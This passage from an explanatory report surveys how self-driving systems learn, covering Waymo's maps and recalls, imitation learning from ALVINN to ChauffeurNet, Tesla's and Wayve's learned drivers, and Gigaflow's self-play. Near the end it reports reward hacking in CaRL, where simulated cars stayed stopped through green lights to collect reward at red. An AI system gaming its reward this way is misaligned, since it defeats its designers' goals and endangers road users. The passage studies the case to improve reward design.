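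Two more recalls in 2026 involved situations where a map can help only partly. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles that might slow down and then enter standing water on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy. Written knowledge has an advantage here, because a team can correct a map for the whole fleet at once without retraining anything.

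NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that might drive at speed through a closed construction zone. A stored map is least useful there because it shows the road as it was before work began. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could teach the cars to detect such zones.

### Whether maps and lidar slow Waymo down

Critics argue that supplying all this is expensive and has to be repeated in every city. The NetEase Technology commentary makes this case by comparing Waymo with Tesla, which uses cameras and no HD maps. It says Waymo has proved that overlapping sensors can reach a very high level of safety but has not brought its costs down. In its view, Tesla can expand faster and more cheaply, though its limits are less well understood. It concludes that neither company has yet disproved the other's approach.

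The claim about cost is stronger than the claim about speed. In October 2026 Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles in five cities within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). That is about a sixth of the area that Bloomberg's estimates imply for the whole service in early September. Map-making is therefore not holding up Waymo's expansion, at least in cities where it already operates. The number of cars is a more plausible constraint, since Bloomberg's estimates add up to fewer than 4,000, and Claims Journal has carried reports that Waymo plans to expand to 20,000.

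A rival that needed no maps and could drive anywhere on its first day would also have to show that it was safe there, and that would take as many miles as it takes Waymo. Maps may even shorten the work, because they give testers a list of every junction and crossing to check.

Waymo has an interest in this argument. Thirumalai told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems" had not met the company's safety standard at its scale, and that the blog post was meant to counter the idea that AI offers a shortcut. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants others to adopt favour a company with years of testing. The tenth lesson, that nothing can replace fully driverless miles, also favours Waymo, which has the most of them. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) reports that Waymo described its design partly to show how it differs from its competitors'.

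Waymo may still be right. It tried end-to-end systems and has more experience than anyone of what goes wrong without a human driver. But it published its conclusion without the comparison behind it, so outsiders cannot tell how far the end-to-end systems fell short or whether a bigger model would have closed the gap.

### Supply, experience and result

Waymo supplies its cars with cameras, lidar and radar, HD maps of every area they serve, recordings of human driving, a vision-language model for general knowledge, and a simulator. It also sets physical and legal limits on their driving, and employs remote workers who help the cars when they request guidance. The cars have driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and tens of billions in simulation. They carry paying passengers in 15 American cities, and on city streets they have about 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious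 injuries than human drivers do. They have also repeatedly broken the rule on stopping for school buses, including after Waymo installed a fix.

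## Learning on real roads: from ALVINN to Tesla and Wayve

Other developers supply far less by hand than Waymo and rely on a network that learns from real driving. This approach is older than Waymo, and its early versions quickly learned to follow a road.

### Three early experiments

In 1989 Dean Pomerleau, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted van. It took in a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels and a coarser image from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions, from sharp left to sharp right. After training on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, it steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre a second.

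Two years later ALVINN could learn a new road from about five minutes of a person's driving. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so this training included no examples of getting back to it. Pomerleau's software therefore shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, showing the road as it would look from a van that had strayed, and calculated the steering that would bring the van back. ALVINN eventually steered for 90 miles on public highways at up to 70 miles an hour. It controlled only the steering, and it needed separate training for each type of road.

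The chip company NVIDIA tried the idea again in 2016 with a larger network, PilotNet, which learned from 72 hours of human driving. Engineers kept only the stretches where the driver was following a lane. Two extra cameras, to the left and right of the main one, recorded how the road looked from off centre, and software again supplied the corrective steering. The network's internal features came to respond to the edges of the road, although nobody had labelled them. On a typical drive in New Jersey, NVIDIA rated the car 98 per cent autonomous, leaving out lane changes and turns from one road to another. Its formula counted each takeover as six seconds of human driving, so 98 per cent means about one takeover every five minutes.

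In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Alex Kendall and colleagues at Wayve, then a new British company, trained a car without examples of human steering. The car learned by trial and error on a 250-metre stretch of road, and a safety driver took over whenever it began to leave its lane. The reward was forward speed and each attempt ended at a takeover, so the car scored more the farther it got on its own. After 11 attempts and about 15 minutes of driving, it completed the stretch without help.

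That version also had a second network, which learned to compress each camera image into a short description. Without it, the car took 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and still needed one takeover in testing. The team had also tuned the learning method in a simulator beforehand and capped the car's speed. But during training, the only information about good driving that came from a person was when the safety driver took over.

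These cars took minutes or days to learn part of the basic control that a person learns in about six hours. None of them had to give way, read a sign or guess what another driver would do.

### Why copying people is not enough

The off-centre images in ALVINN and PilotNet addressed a weakness of imitation learning that Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell of Carnegie Mellon analysed mathematically in 2010. Suppose a policy copies people so well that, in the situations people get into, it chooses the wrong action only once in a thousand steps (ε = 0.001). If it makes ten decisions a second, a one-minute drive has T = 600 steps. If the car is back in a familiar situation after each mistake, the expected number of wrong steps is

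εT = 0.001 × 600 = 0.6

But a mistake may leave the car in a position that no recording contains, such as straddling a lane marking at an angle. The policy has had no training there, so it is likely to make another mistake and move even farther from anything familiar. If it never recovers, a single early mistake spoils the rest of the drive. Ross and Bagnell showed that the expected number of wrong steps can then be as high as

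εT² = 0.001 × 600² = 360

The total reaches 360 only if the mistakes come at the start. A policy with a 60 per cent chance of getting the first step wrong, and no other faults, averages one mistake per thousand steps. If the car never recovers, it spends 360 of its 600 steps going wrong on average. If every step carries the same small risk instead, the average falls to about 150. An open-loop test would give an error rate of one in a thousand in both cases.

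In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner drives, an expert records the right action for each situation the learner reaches, and the learner trains on those answers and drives again. If the expert can always recover from a mistake with little added error, the total error goes back to growing in proportion to T. But on a public road, this means letting a half-trained car make mistakes.

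Waymo's researchers created the mistakes artificially instead. Their 2018 system, ChauffeurNet, learned from about 30 million examples, roughly 60 days of continuous driving. Its input was a drawing of the scene from above, with the map, traffic lights and other road users already marked. The researchers altered recorded paths by moving the car up to half a metre sideways and turning it at an angle, then drew a smooth path back to where the human had ended up. Some of the altered paths hit something or left the road, giving the network examples of bad driving. The researchers added penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and they switched off imitation for part of the training so that the penalties would have more influence.

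In simulation, a version trained only to copy human drivers got stuck behind a parked car and could not recover when the researchers displaced it on a bend. The full version got around the parked car and recovered on the bend, and it later drove a real car on a test track.

By 2022 Waymo was combining imitation with reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Yiren Lu and colleagues trained a policy in simulation on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. They rewarded it for matching the human's actions and penalised it for colliding or leaving the road. They expected the recordings to guide the policy in situations with plenty of data and the penalties to guide it elsewhere. Imitation alone did well in easy scenarios, but in the most dangerous ones the combined method cut failures by more than 38 per cent.

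### Practising in a simulator that learned from video

ALVINN, PilotNet and ChauffeurNet all depended on engineers to work out how a car should return to its lane. The company comma.ai, which makes a driver-assistance system called openpilot for ordinary cars, has found a way to learn that too. Santana and Hotz (2016), in *Learning a Driving Simulator*, had trained a network to predict road video without a graphics engine, and its pictures stayed realistic for several frames. Nine years later Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, used a far more capable version to train the system that steers customers' cars. One round of practice works like this:

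1. The world model receives two seconds of a real recording, plus one second from a few seconds later in the same recording.
2. The policy chooses how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate. A separate model of the car works out where that would put it, allowing for effects such as wind and slow steering.
3. The world model generates the camera image from that position.
4. The world model also predicts a path from there to the place where the human driver ended up, and the policy trains to follow it.

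Without the later second of video, the world model does not steer a badly placed car back towards normal driving. The policy never receives this video, so it has to learn to recover using only what a driver could see at the time.

Goff and colleagues compared this policy with one that learned only by copying recordings, and with one that practised in a simpler simulator, which warps real images to show the view from a slightly different position. They tested the policies in a separate, hand-built simulator. The last column gives each policy's average error in predicting the human's path on recordings.

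| Training | Settled into lane (of 24) | Changed lane (of 20) | Error on recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 5 | 8 | 0.361 |
| Warped images | 24 | 20 | 0.369 |
| Learned simulator | 24 | 19 | 0.394 |

The policy that best matched human drivers on recordings was by far the worst at driving, as the argument about compounding errors predicts.

The learned simulator did no better than the warped images on these simple tests. Its advantage should appear in harder situations, because other cars in warped images cannot react, and warping fails when the car moves more than about four metres from its recorded position. Over about two months of real driving by 500 users, the policy trained in the learned simulator was in use for 52 per cent of the distance, compared with 48 per cent for the policy trained on warped images. These figures measure how willing people were to use the system,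 not how safely it drove.

The designers wrote no driving rules into the policy, but they did supply the model of the car, an image compressor already trained on general pictures, and a signal that tells the policy when to change lanes. They also limited the policy to about 700 bits of information from each image so that it could not learn to exploit flaws in the simulated pictures. In customers' cars, the policy only steers, while a conventional radar cruise control handles the speed.

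### What more data is worth

Earlier arguments about whether a bigger network could learn to drive from less data relied on a curve fitted to text, but Waymo has fitted the same kind of curve to driving. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 networks, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict how a Waymo car and the road users around it would move over the next 11 seconds. The data came from 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, all driven by people.

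Prediction error fell along a power law as computation increased. The most efficient way to use ten times the computation was to make the network about 4.3 times bigger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. For the same amount of computation, the best network was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which left much more of the computation for data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because ordinary driving is so repetitive that a network needs a lot of it to encounter the rarer situations.

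This weakens the suggestion that the car's computer limits learning. Even the largest network in the study was more than 250 times smaller than the largest that Tesla's current computer could hold. But the networks received a ready-made list of objects, lanes and traffic lights, and a network that also had to interpret camera images might need to be far larger.

The study also tested closed-loop driving in 30-second simulated scenarios. At every step the system generated 128 possible plans and chose one close to the average of the rest, with some preference for progress. The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve. Under a power law, each halving of the failures that scaling can remove takes the same multiple of computation. If failures fell with the fifth root of computation, for example, halving them would take 32 times as much computation and about 4.6 times the data, which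 for this study would be some two million hours.

Both curves fit the data better with a floor that scaling does not remove. For prediction error, the researchers could not tell whether the floor came from real unpredictability in traffic or from the limited data and simplified inputs. A scenario also counted as a failure if the car made much more or much less progress than the human had, so the score partly measures how much it drove like a person. Every closed-loop test was in simulation, although Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* treats the result as evidence about real roads.

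Open-loop scores and closed-loop driving improved together here, whereas in comma.ai's experiment they moved in opposite directions. Baniodeh and colleagues point out that they changed only the scale, not the design or training method. So open-loop scores may be reasonable for predicting whether a bigger version of the same system will drive better, but poor for comparing systems that learned differently.

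### Tesla's switch to a learned driver

Tesla has more recorded driving than any other company. For years its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD), used networks mainly to recognise lanes and objects, while hand-written code decided much of what the car did. In early 2024 the company replaced more than 300,000 lines of that code for city streets with a single network trained on millions of video clips. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, the learned planner did not work well until it had trained on about a million clips, and it became really good after 1.5 million. People reviewed the clips to pick examples of good driving. The cars use cameras but no lidar, and they do not need HD maps.

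In customers' cars, a person must still supervise Tesla's use of this technology. This supervised version had 1.74 million subscribers by the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a report for the Chinese news service Tencent. *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has promised to let customers' cars drive unsupervised in 2027.

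The other use is a taxi service, which runs a modified version of the software. It began in Austin in June 2025 with a Tesla employee monitoring each car, and the company started removing these monitors in January 2026. Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) dates the first unsupervised rides in Dallas and Houston to April. In September Tesla added the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the car meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026).

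By the end of September the cars had driven nearly two million miles without a person inside to supervise. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included miles driven with monitors or during testing before the service opened. He cites a public tracker's estimate of more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida.

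#### Crashes and interventions

A federal order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, so most of the public evidence comes from Tesla's own filings, as interpreted by journalists and critics. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) covered a period when the cars mostly had human monitors. Fortune (2026) estimated that the cars had driven 800,000 miles by then, or about 57,000 miles per crash. Tesla's own figure for the average American driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

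Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes by the driverless cars up to the end of September, or about one every 83,000 miles. Tesla's mileage figures suggest that the cars' crash rate fell, although the newsletter argues that crashes are rising faster than miles. The cars had covered 380,000 miles by late July and crashed nine times from May to July, or once per 42,000 miles. In August and September they crashed 15 times in about 1.6 million miles, or once per 107,000. The crash and mileage periods don't match exactly, but a mismatch of a week or two would not reverse the trend.

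Comparing these rates with human ones is harder because Tesla must report many minor bumps that a person would never mention to the police. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes eight crashes in the Cybercab's first two months. But according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four of them happened on driverless taxi duty, at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, and the two that caused injuries happened during tests with a driver.

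Crashes that injure someone make a better comparison. Motorhead mentions one among the 24, and it put someone in hospital. Over two million miles, human drivers would have about eight injury crashes at the benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, and Waymo's cars would have between one and two at their own rate. This is encouraging for Tesla, but the benchmark was not designed for the streets where Tesla operates, and two million miles is too few to show which company's cars are safer.

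Tesla's published crash comparisons do not show how often a person has to step in. For its taxis, interventions become public mainly when they end in a crash. The newsletter Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote worker was driving the car, three of them since January. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company. Tesla's cars may also have a problem similar to Waymo's with school buses. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition that cites three videos as evidence, and the agency is still evaluating it.

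The supervised version has a much longer record, but it is even harder to interpret. Motorhead counts 950 crashes in which an airbag deployed between January and September 2026, 414 of them off the highway. Tesla says that cars using the software have about nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. It bases the average for human drivers on government estimates of miles and crashes, which include old cars and drunk drivers, while its figure for the software measures the software and an attentive person together. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, add that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about individual crashes.

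### Wayve's expansion without maps

Wayve has moved from trial and error on one road to a single network that learns from large amounts of recorded driving. Unlike Tesla, it sells its software to carmakers, so the system has to work with different combinations of cameras and other sensors. The network also produces what the company calls a safety map to identify safe paths. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026) reports that Wayve's engineers argue hand-written safety rules become unreliable in situations their authors did not foresee.

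Kendall, now the chief executive, expects to enter new markets quickly because Wayve does not have to map roads or write code for local customs. The company says it has tested the system in hundreds of cities without doing either. In 2025 it reported that a system trained mainly in Britain needed about 500 hours of American data, gathered over eight weeks, to drive as well in the United States as in Britain. This is the most useful figure Wayve has released on how much data a new country requires, because it separates general driving skill from local knowledge. Americans drive on the other side of the road and may turn right at many red lights, and the network learned these differences from examples instead of rules. However, the comparison is Wayve's own, and it measures performance relative to Britain, not safety in either country.

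Wayve's public service is still small. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying Uber passengers in London, with a licensed driver at the wheel. Wayve (2026) says the cars can go anywhere in the city except the airports. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, reports that the transport authority approved up to 15 vehicles for one year. Wayve has shown that its cars can drive in many places, but not yet that they can do so without a person ready to take over.

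Nissan plans to use the system in a people carrier in the year ending March 2028. Its technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls it the "most advanced" but says it is hard to see how it makes decisions. Siddartha Khastgir, who studies safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that such systems should be faster to develop and launch, but would not call either approach safer. Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon, expects deploying driverless systems safely across the United States to take at least another decade.

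### The "false summit"

In August 2026 Waymo wrote that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit". It argued that a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because people and simulations may otherwise hide its faults. Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* took this as aimed at Tesla, though Waymo named no one.

Electrek quotes no reply from Tesla. The closest thing to a reply came a month earlier, when Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, presented the first 380,000 unsupervised miles. According to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, he said any incidents involved other road users hitting a stationary Tesla. Musk has responded with a series of deadlines. The latest, reported in Autohaus' *Musk*, is that Teslas will be able to drive themselves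 everywhere in 2027.

Waymo's criticism makes one claim about learning and another about proof, and the claim about learning is open to doubt. In supervised driving, as in DAgger, the software gets itself into situations and a person corrects it, which should teach it more than recordings of people driving. Waymo's own scaling study found that failures in simulation kept falling with more human-driven data. But supervisors usually take over before a mistake has developed, so no one finds out what the car would have done next. They also take over because they are impatient or nervous, so their corrections are an unreliable guide to what the software did wrong.

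Waymo's argument about proof is stronger, since a record of supervised driving cannot show how the software performs alone. To show that it is no worse than human drivers in Waymo's cities, Tesla would need about 14 million driverless miles without a fatal or serious crash, or about 22 million with one. The 10 million miles Tesla has announced would be too few even if all of them were driverless. Still, Tesla did turn a driver-assistance system into one that carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so the route Waymo warns against can lead at least that far.

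### Supply, experience and result

| System | Supplied | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALVINN | Corrective steering for shifted images | About five minutes of human driving for each road | Steered for 90 miles on highways |
| PilotNet | Selected lane-following data, off-centre cameras, corrective steering | 72 hours of human driving | Followed roads with about one takeover every five minutes |
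| Wayve, 2018 | Reward for speed, safety driver's takeovers, settings tuned in simulation | About 15 minutes of trial and error | Followed a 250-metre stretch of road |
| ChauffeurNet | Map, list of objects, invented mistakes, penalties | About 60 days of human driving | Recovered from errors in simulation and drove on a test track |
| comma.ai, 2025 | Model of the car, general image compressor | Some 6,700 hours of video for the learned simulator, then practice inside it | Steers customers' cars under supervision |
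| Tesla | Cameras, selected recordings of customers' driving, remote drivers as a fallback | Millions of video clips, about 10 billion supervised miles | Driverless taxis, mostly in Texas and Florida, with 24 reported crashes in nearly two million miles |
| Wayve, 2026 | Cameras and other sensors, recorded driving | Tests in hundreds of cities, and about 500 hours of local data to adapt to America | Carries passengers across London with a driver at the wheel |

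## Gigaflow: driving learned entirely in simulation

Most of the systems in the last section learned by copying people. In 2025 researchers at Apple trained a driving policy without any recordings of human drivers. It learned by self-play, as AlphaGo Zero did. The team first had to write a simulator, Gigaflow, for it to practise in. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* that the policy outscored specialised systems on three public driving tests without training on any of them.

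### The simulated world

Gigaflow uses eight road maps from CARLA, a public driving simulator, with 136 kilometres of lanes in total. The software stretches, skews and mirrors the maps to make 128 versions. Each simulated world starts with up to 150 road users in random places. Each road user gets a destination and up to three points to pass on the way, but the traffic situations are not scripted.

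One policy controls every road user. They behave differently because the simulator gives each one its own size (from 0.8 to 7 metres long), response to throttle and steering, and reward weights, which the policy receives as inputs. The same network can therefore squeeze a narrow vehicle past an obstacle, make a U-turn in a compact car and use a three-point turn for a longer one. It does not receive other road users' destinations or reward weights, so it has to drive among them without access to their intentions.

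Every 0.3 seconds the policy receives four kinds of information:

- its own speed, steering angle and position in the lane
- the position, size, direction and speed of the 20 nearest road users within 200 metres
- the shape of the road, with the remaining distance to the next goal marked along the lanes, much as a satnav would
- nearby stop lines and the colour of the traffic lights

It then chooses one of 12 actions, each combining one of four changes in forward acceleration with one of three in sideways acceleration. A model of the vehicle computes where the action takes the car.

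The designers also made this world unreliable. They varied how long traffic lights stayed on each colour and removed many of the lights. Up to 5 per cent of drivers sometimes failed to detect other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes braked sharply for no reason. The policy learned to survive near these impaired drivers but did not train on their actions.

### What the drivers were paid for

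The reward has nine terms. The simulator randomly draws most of their weights (w in the table) for each driver at the start of each episode.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the destination | +1 |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in metres per second), with w from 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w, with w from 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line on red | −w, with w from 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk | −w for each limit exceeded, with w from 0 to 0.1 |
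| Poor position or direction in the lane | Up to about −0.28 a second for driving the wrong way at 10 metres per second |
| Reversing | Up to −0.0075 a second |
| Moving along the lane at more than 2.5 metres per second | +0.0025 a second |
| Time spent moving | −0.000025 a second |

A driver with the highest collision weight loses 4 points for hitting something at 10 metres per second, as much as it gains from reaching four goals. A driver with a weight of 0 loses only 1 point for the same collision and will take more risks. The drivers on the road during training therefore include cautious ones, some who run red lights and a few who go against the traffic.

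The designers had to adjust the simulation to suit the reward. The policy discounts future rewards by 0.1 per cent for each 0.3-second step, so a ten-second red light makes the next goal worth about 3 per cent less, and a one-minute light would make it worth 18 per cent less. They capped red lights at ten seconds so that drivers with a substantial red-light penalty would never gain by running a light. In the tests, the policy also waited at lights longer than ten seconds.

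### A small network and a great deal of practice

Gigaflow trains two networks with about three million parameters each. The first is the policy, and the second, called the critic, estimates how much reward a driver can expect from its current situation. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it turns out worse. The difference between the outcome and the estimate is called the advantage.

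On a clear, straight road the critic's predictions are nearly always right, so there is almost nothing to learn. Gigaflow therefore discards every sample whose advantage, positive or negative, is smaller than 1 per cent of a running average of the largest. If the largest advantages are around 3 points, it discards anything smaller than 0.03 in either direction. This filter removed about 80 per cent of the samples and raised training speed from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second. It also seems to have improved the driving. In shorter runs, a version without the filter levelled off at a lower score on one CARLA test and ran out of time on up to 5 per cent of its goals. The result fits what Waymo's researchers suspected about repetitive driving.

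The full run simulated a trillion steps, equal to 1.6 billion kilometres and about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. That is almost four times the distance Waymo's cars have covered without a human driver. The team estimates a cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, which puts the full run at under $8,000. The simulated cars covered the same 136 kilometres of lanes nearly 12 million times.

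The team saved versions of the system at different points in training and tested them on a road where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided one another but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, or 90 million kilometres, they all got through. Learning to merge three streams of traffic without lights took the full trillion steps.

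### Results against specialists

All three tests are closed-loop. CARLA's routes are one to three kilometres long and include staged hazards, such as a pedestrian who runs into the road. nuPlan rebuilds 15-second scenes from recorded drives in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, and Waymax does the same with eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best specialist |
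|---|---|---|
| CARLA (average of three sets of routes) | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, with traffic that reacts | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | At most 94.3 |

The CARLA specialist was a program of hand-written rules, and the Waymax specialist had learned by imitation. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call all three results zero-shot, meaning the policy had no training on the tests. That description fits nuPlan and Waymax better than CARLA, because the training maps were altered versions of CARLA's own. Waymax has no overall score, so the team devised one, but the Gigaflow policy also did much better on the standard measures. It collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes, compared with 4.59 per cent for the imitation learner.

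#### The hand-written planner

For two years the system to beat on nuPlan had been a planner whose driving decisions all came from hand-written rules. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built it on a formula from 2000, the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²)

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front, s\* its desired gap, and a its maximum acceleration. Suppose a is 1 metre per second squared, v₀ is 15 metres per second and s\* is 20 metres. At 10 metres per second with a 40-metre gap, the car accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to 20 metres, it slows at 0.2 metres per second squared.

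The planner works in four steps:

1. It finds the centre line of the lanes along the route.
2. It assumes that everyone else will continue at their current speed and direction.
3. It applies the formula with five target speeds and three sideways positions, which gives 15 possible paths, and simulates each for four seconds.
4. It scores the paths for safety, progress, legality and comfort, and follows the best one. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, it brakes hard.

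A version of this planner won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams. Its learned component handled only the part of the plan more than two seconds ahead, which did not affect how the car drove. With reactive traffic, the hand-written planner scored 92 and the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72. A replay of the original human driver scored only 80, probably because a recording cannot respond when the simulated traffic does something new.

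The planner could not even change lanes, so its success partly reflects how easy the test is. Its scoring closely resembles nuPlan's own, and the simulated cars around it follow the same kind of formula. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which introduced results on the benchmark, warns that this similarity may favour planners based on the formula. The planner's few rules work well in routine traffic but poorly where drivers have to negotiate. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues tested it on 1,000 scenes selected for difficult interactions, where it scored 24 out of 100 and their own self-play policy scored 45. On randomly chosen scenes, the planner scored 64 and the policy 58.

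Gigaflow's lead of 1.7 points over the hand-written planner is therefore weak evidence that it is a much better driver. The more impressive result is that one policy matched or beat systems that people had designed or trained for each test, without being adapted to any of them.

#### The remaining collisions

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched every collision and published the videos. On nuPlan there were 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes. In nine, either the scene began with an impossible arrangement or faulty sensor data made a road user appear inside the car. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car, and in two another driver ran a red light. On Waymax there were 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The team attributed 104 to the simulated traffic and 78 to scenes that began in collision, and judged that its policy could have avoided the other five.

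This suggests that the policy scored close to the best possible on both tests, although the people assigning the blame had built the policy. Their explanation is less complete for CARLA, where they give only examples of the test's faults. They attribute 20 per cent of the infractions to pedestrians or cyclists who darted out, 33 per cent to gridlock among CARLA's own cars and 16 per cent to unreliable checks for red lights and stop signs, which leaves nearly a third unexplained.

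### What 17.5 years between incidents means

Gigaflow's best-known result is that its driver covers more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. The team compares this with American drivers, who have one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres.

That figure comes from a special test in Gigaflow itself. The team put 50 vehicles in each world, all controlled by one policy with its weights set for careful driving. They removed the random disturbances from the vehicles' motion, restored ordinary traffic lights, and let the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. They made each driver treat its vehicle as ten centimetres larger on every side. An incident meant a collision or leaving the road, so running a red light did not count.

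The 17.5 years therefore measure how well copies of one careful driver avoid each other when their information is accurate. They don't measure how well the cars obey traffic law, or how safe they would be among people, on real roads or with real sensors.

The policy's collision rate depends heavily on the other drivers around it. The 44,097 Waymax scenes add up to about 98 hours of driving, so its five avoidable collisions amount to about one every 20 hours. This rate is far too high for ordinary driving, because the scenes are short, busier than usual and full of simulated cars that sometimes swerve into others. But Waymax does test the policy among drivers that Gigaflow had not trained.

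Distelzweig and colleagues found the same weakness in self-play policies trained for 100 billion steps. These policies rarely caused collisions when driving among copies of themselves but caused about ten times as many among cars following the Intelligent Driver Model, and more training did not help. Adding terms for comfort and lane position to the reward widened the gap. They credit Gigaflow's varied reward weights with narrowing it, since each driver practises among neighbours with many different styles. But they note that the method needs enormous amounts of practice and that someone still has to choose the ranges for the weights.

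### Whether the reward was minimal

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward function "minimalistic". In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues count "nine individually tuned reward terms" and describe this kind of design as brittle and labour-intensive. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote both papers, so the disagreement is partly about which comparison matters.

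Gigaflow's reward specifies less than a hand-written planner does, but more than AlphaGo Zero's reward, which depended only on who won. The policy learned to merge, overtake and turn left across traffic, though nothing in the reward describes how. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that a car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Gigaflow's reward includes a term to discourage each of these behaviors.

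The lane term also determines which side of the road the cars drive on, which self-play alone would leave to chance. Gigaflow's maps give every lane a direction, and most drivers lose points for ignoring it. Cars trained on mirrored maps can then drive on the right in Boston or on the left in Singapore.

The simulator draws most of the reward weights at random, so people didn't tune each one, but they did choose the ranges and many of the details. For instance, the time penalty stops when a car stands still, which makes drivers more patient at junctions. The team also found that the small reward for moving forward sped up early learning and reduced gridlock.

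A comparison with Distelzweig and colleagues' policy suggests that such terms can matter a lot. That policy, rewarded only for reaching goals and avoiding crashes and road edges, scored 39 out of 100 for comfort on nuPlan, while Gigaflow, which penalised harsh movements, scored 96. Gigaflow also had ten times as much practice, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

Some later projects have added to the list. *Pictura* (2026) uses eleven terms, including a penalty for speeding, which Gigaflow lacked. *Argus* (2026) also penalises speeding and treats stop signs like red lights. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate rewards, goals and laws of motion, whereas Gigaflow used one vehicle model for all of them.

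Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, took the opposite approach. They had trained cars with an older reward for matching an ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. Some cars learned to stay stopped through green lights so they could collect more reward for standing still when the light turned red again. This is reward hacking, in which a learner scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to published driving rewards and found problems in nearly all of them.

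CaRL rewards a car only for the share of the route it completes. A crash ends the drive, and speeding reduces the reward. The reward cannot exceed 100 per cent of the route, so a car gains nothing by waiting at a green light. When the researchers processed four times as much experience in each training update, the score under an older, more detailed reward fell from 34 to 2, while the score under CaRL's rose from 21 to 38. This supports the view that detailed guidance can get in the way as training grows. But CaRL also penalises running red lights and discomfort, so its designers still supplied much of the same knowledge, in a form that was harder to exploit.

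### A second attempt in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu in Estonia want to use self-play to drive a real car in their city. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) built a system similar to Gigaflow using the public simulator PufferDrive and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They trained two small networks, one similar to Gigaflow's and the other a Transformer, the design behind most language models.

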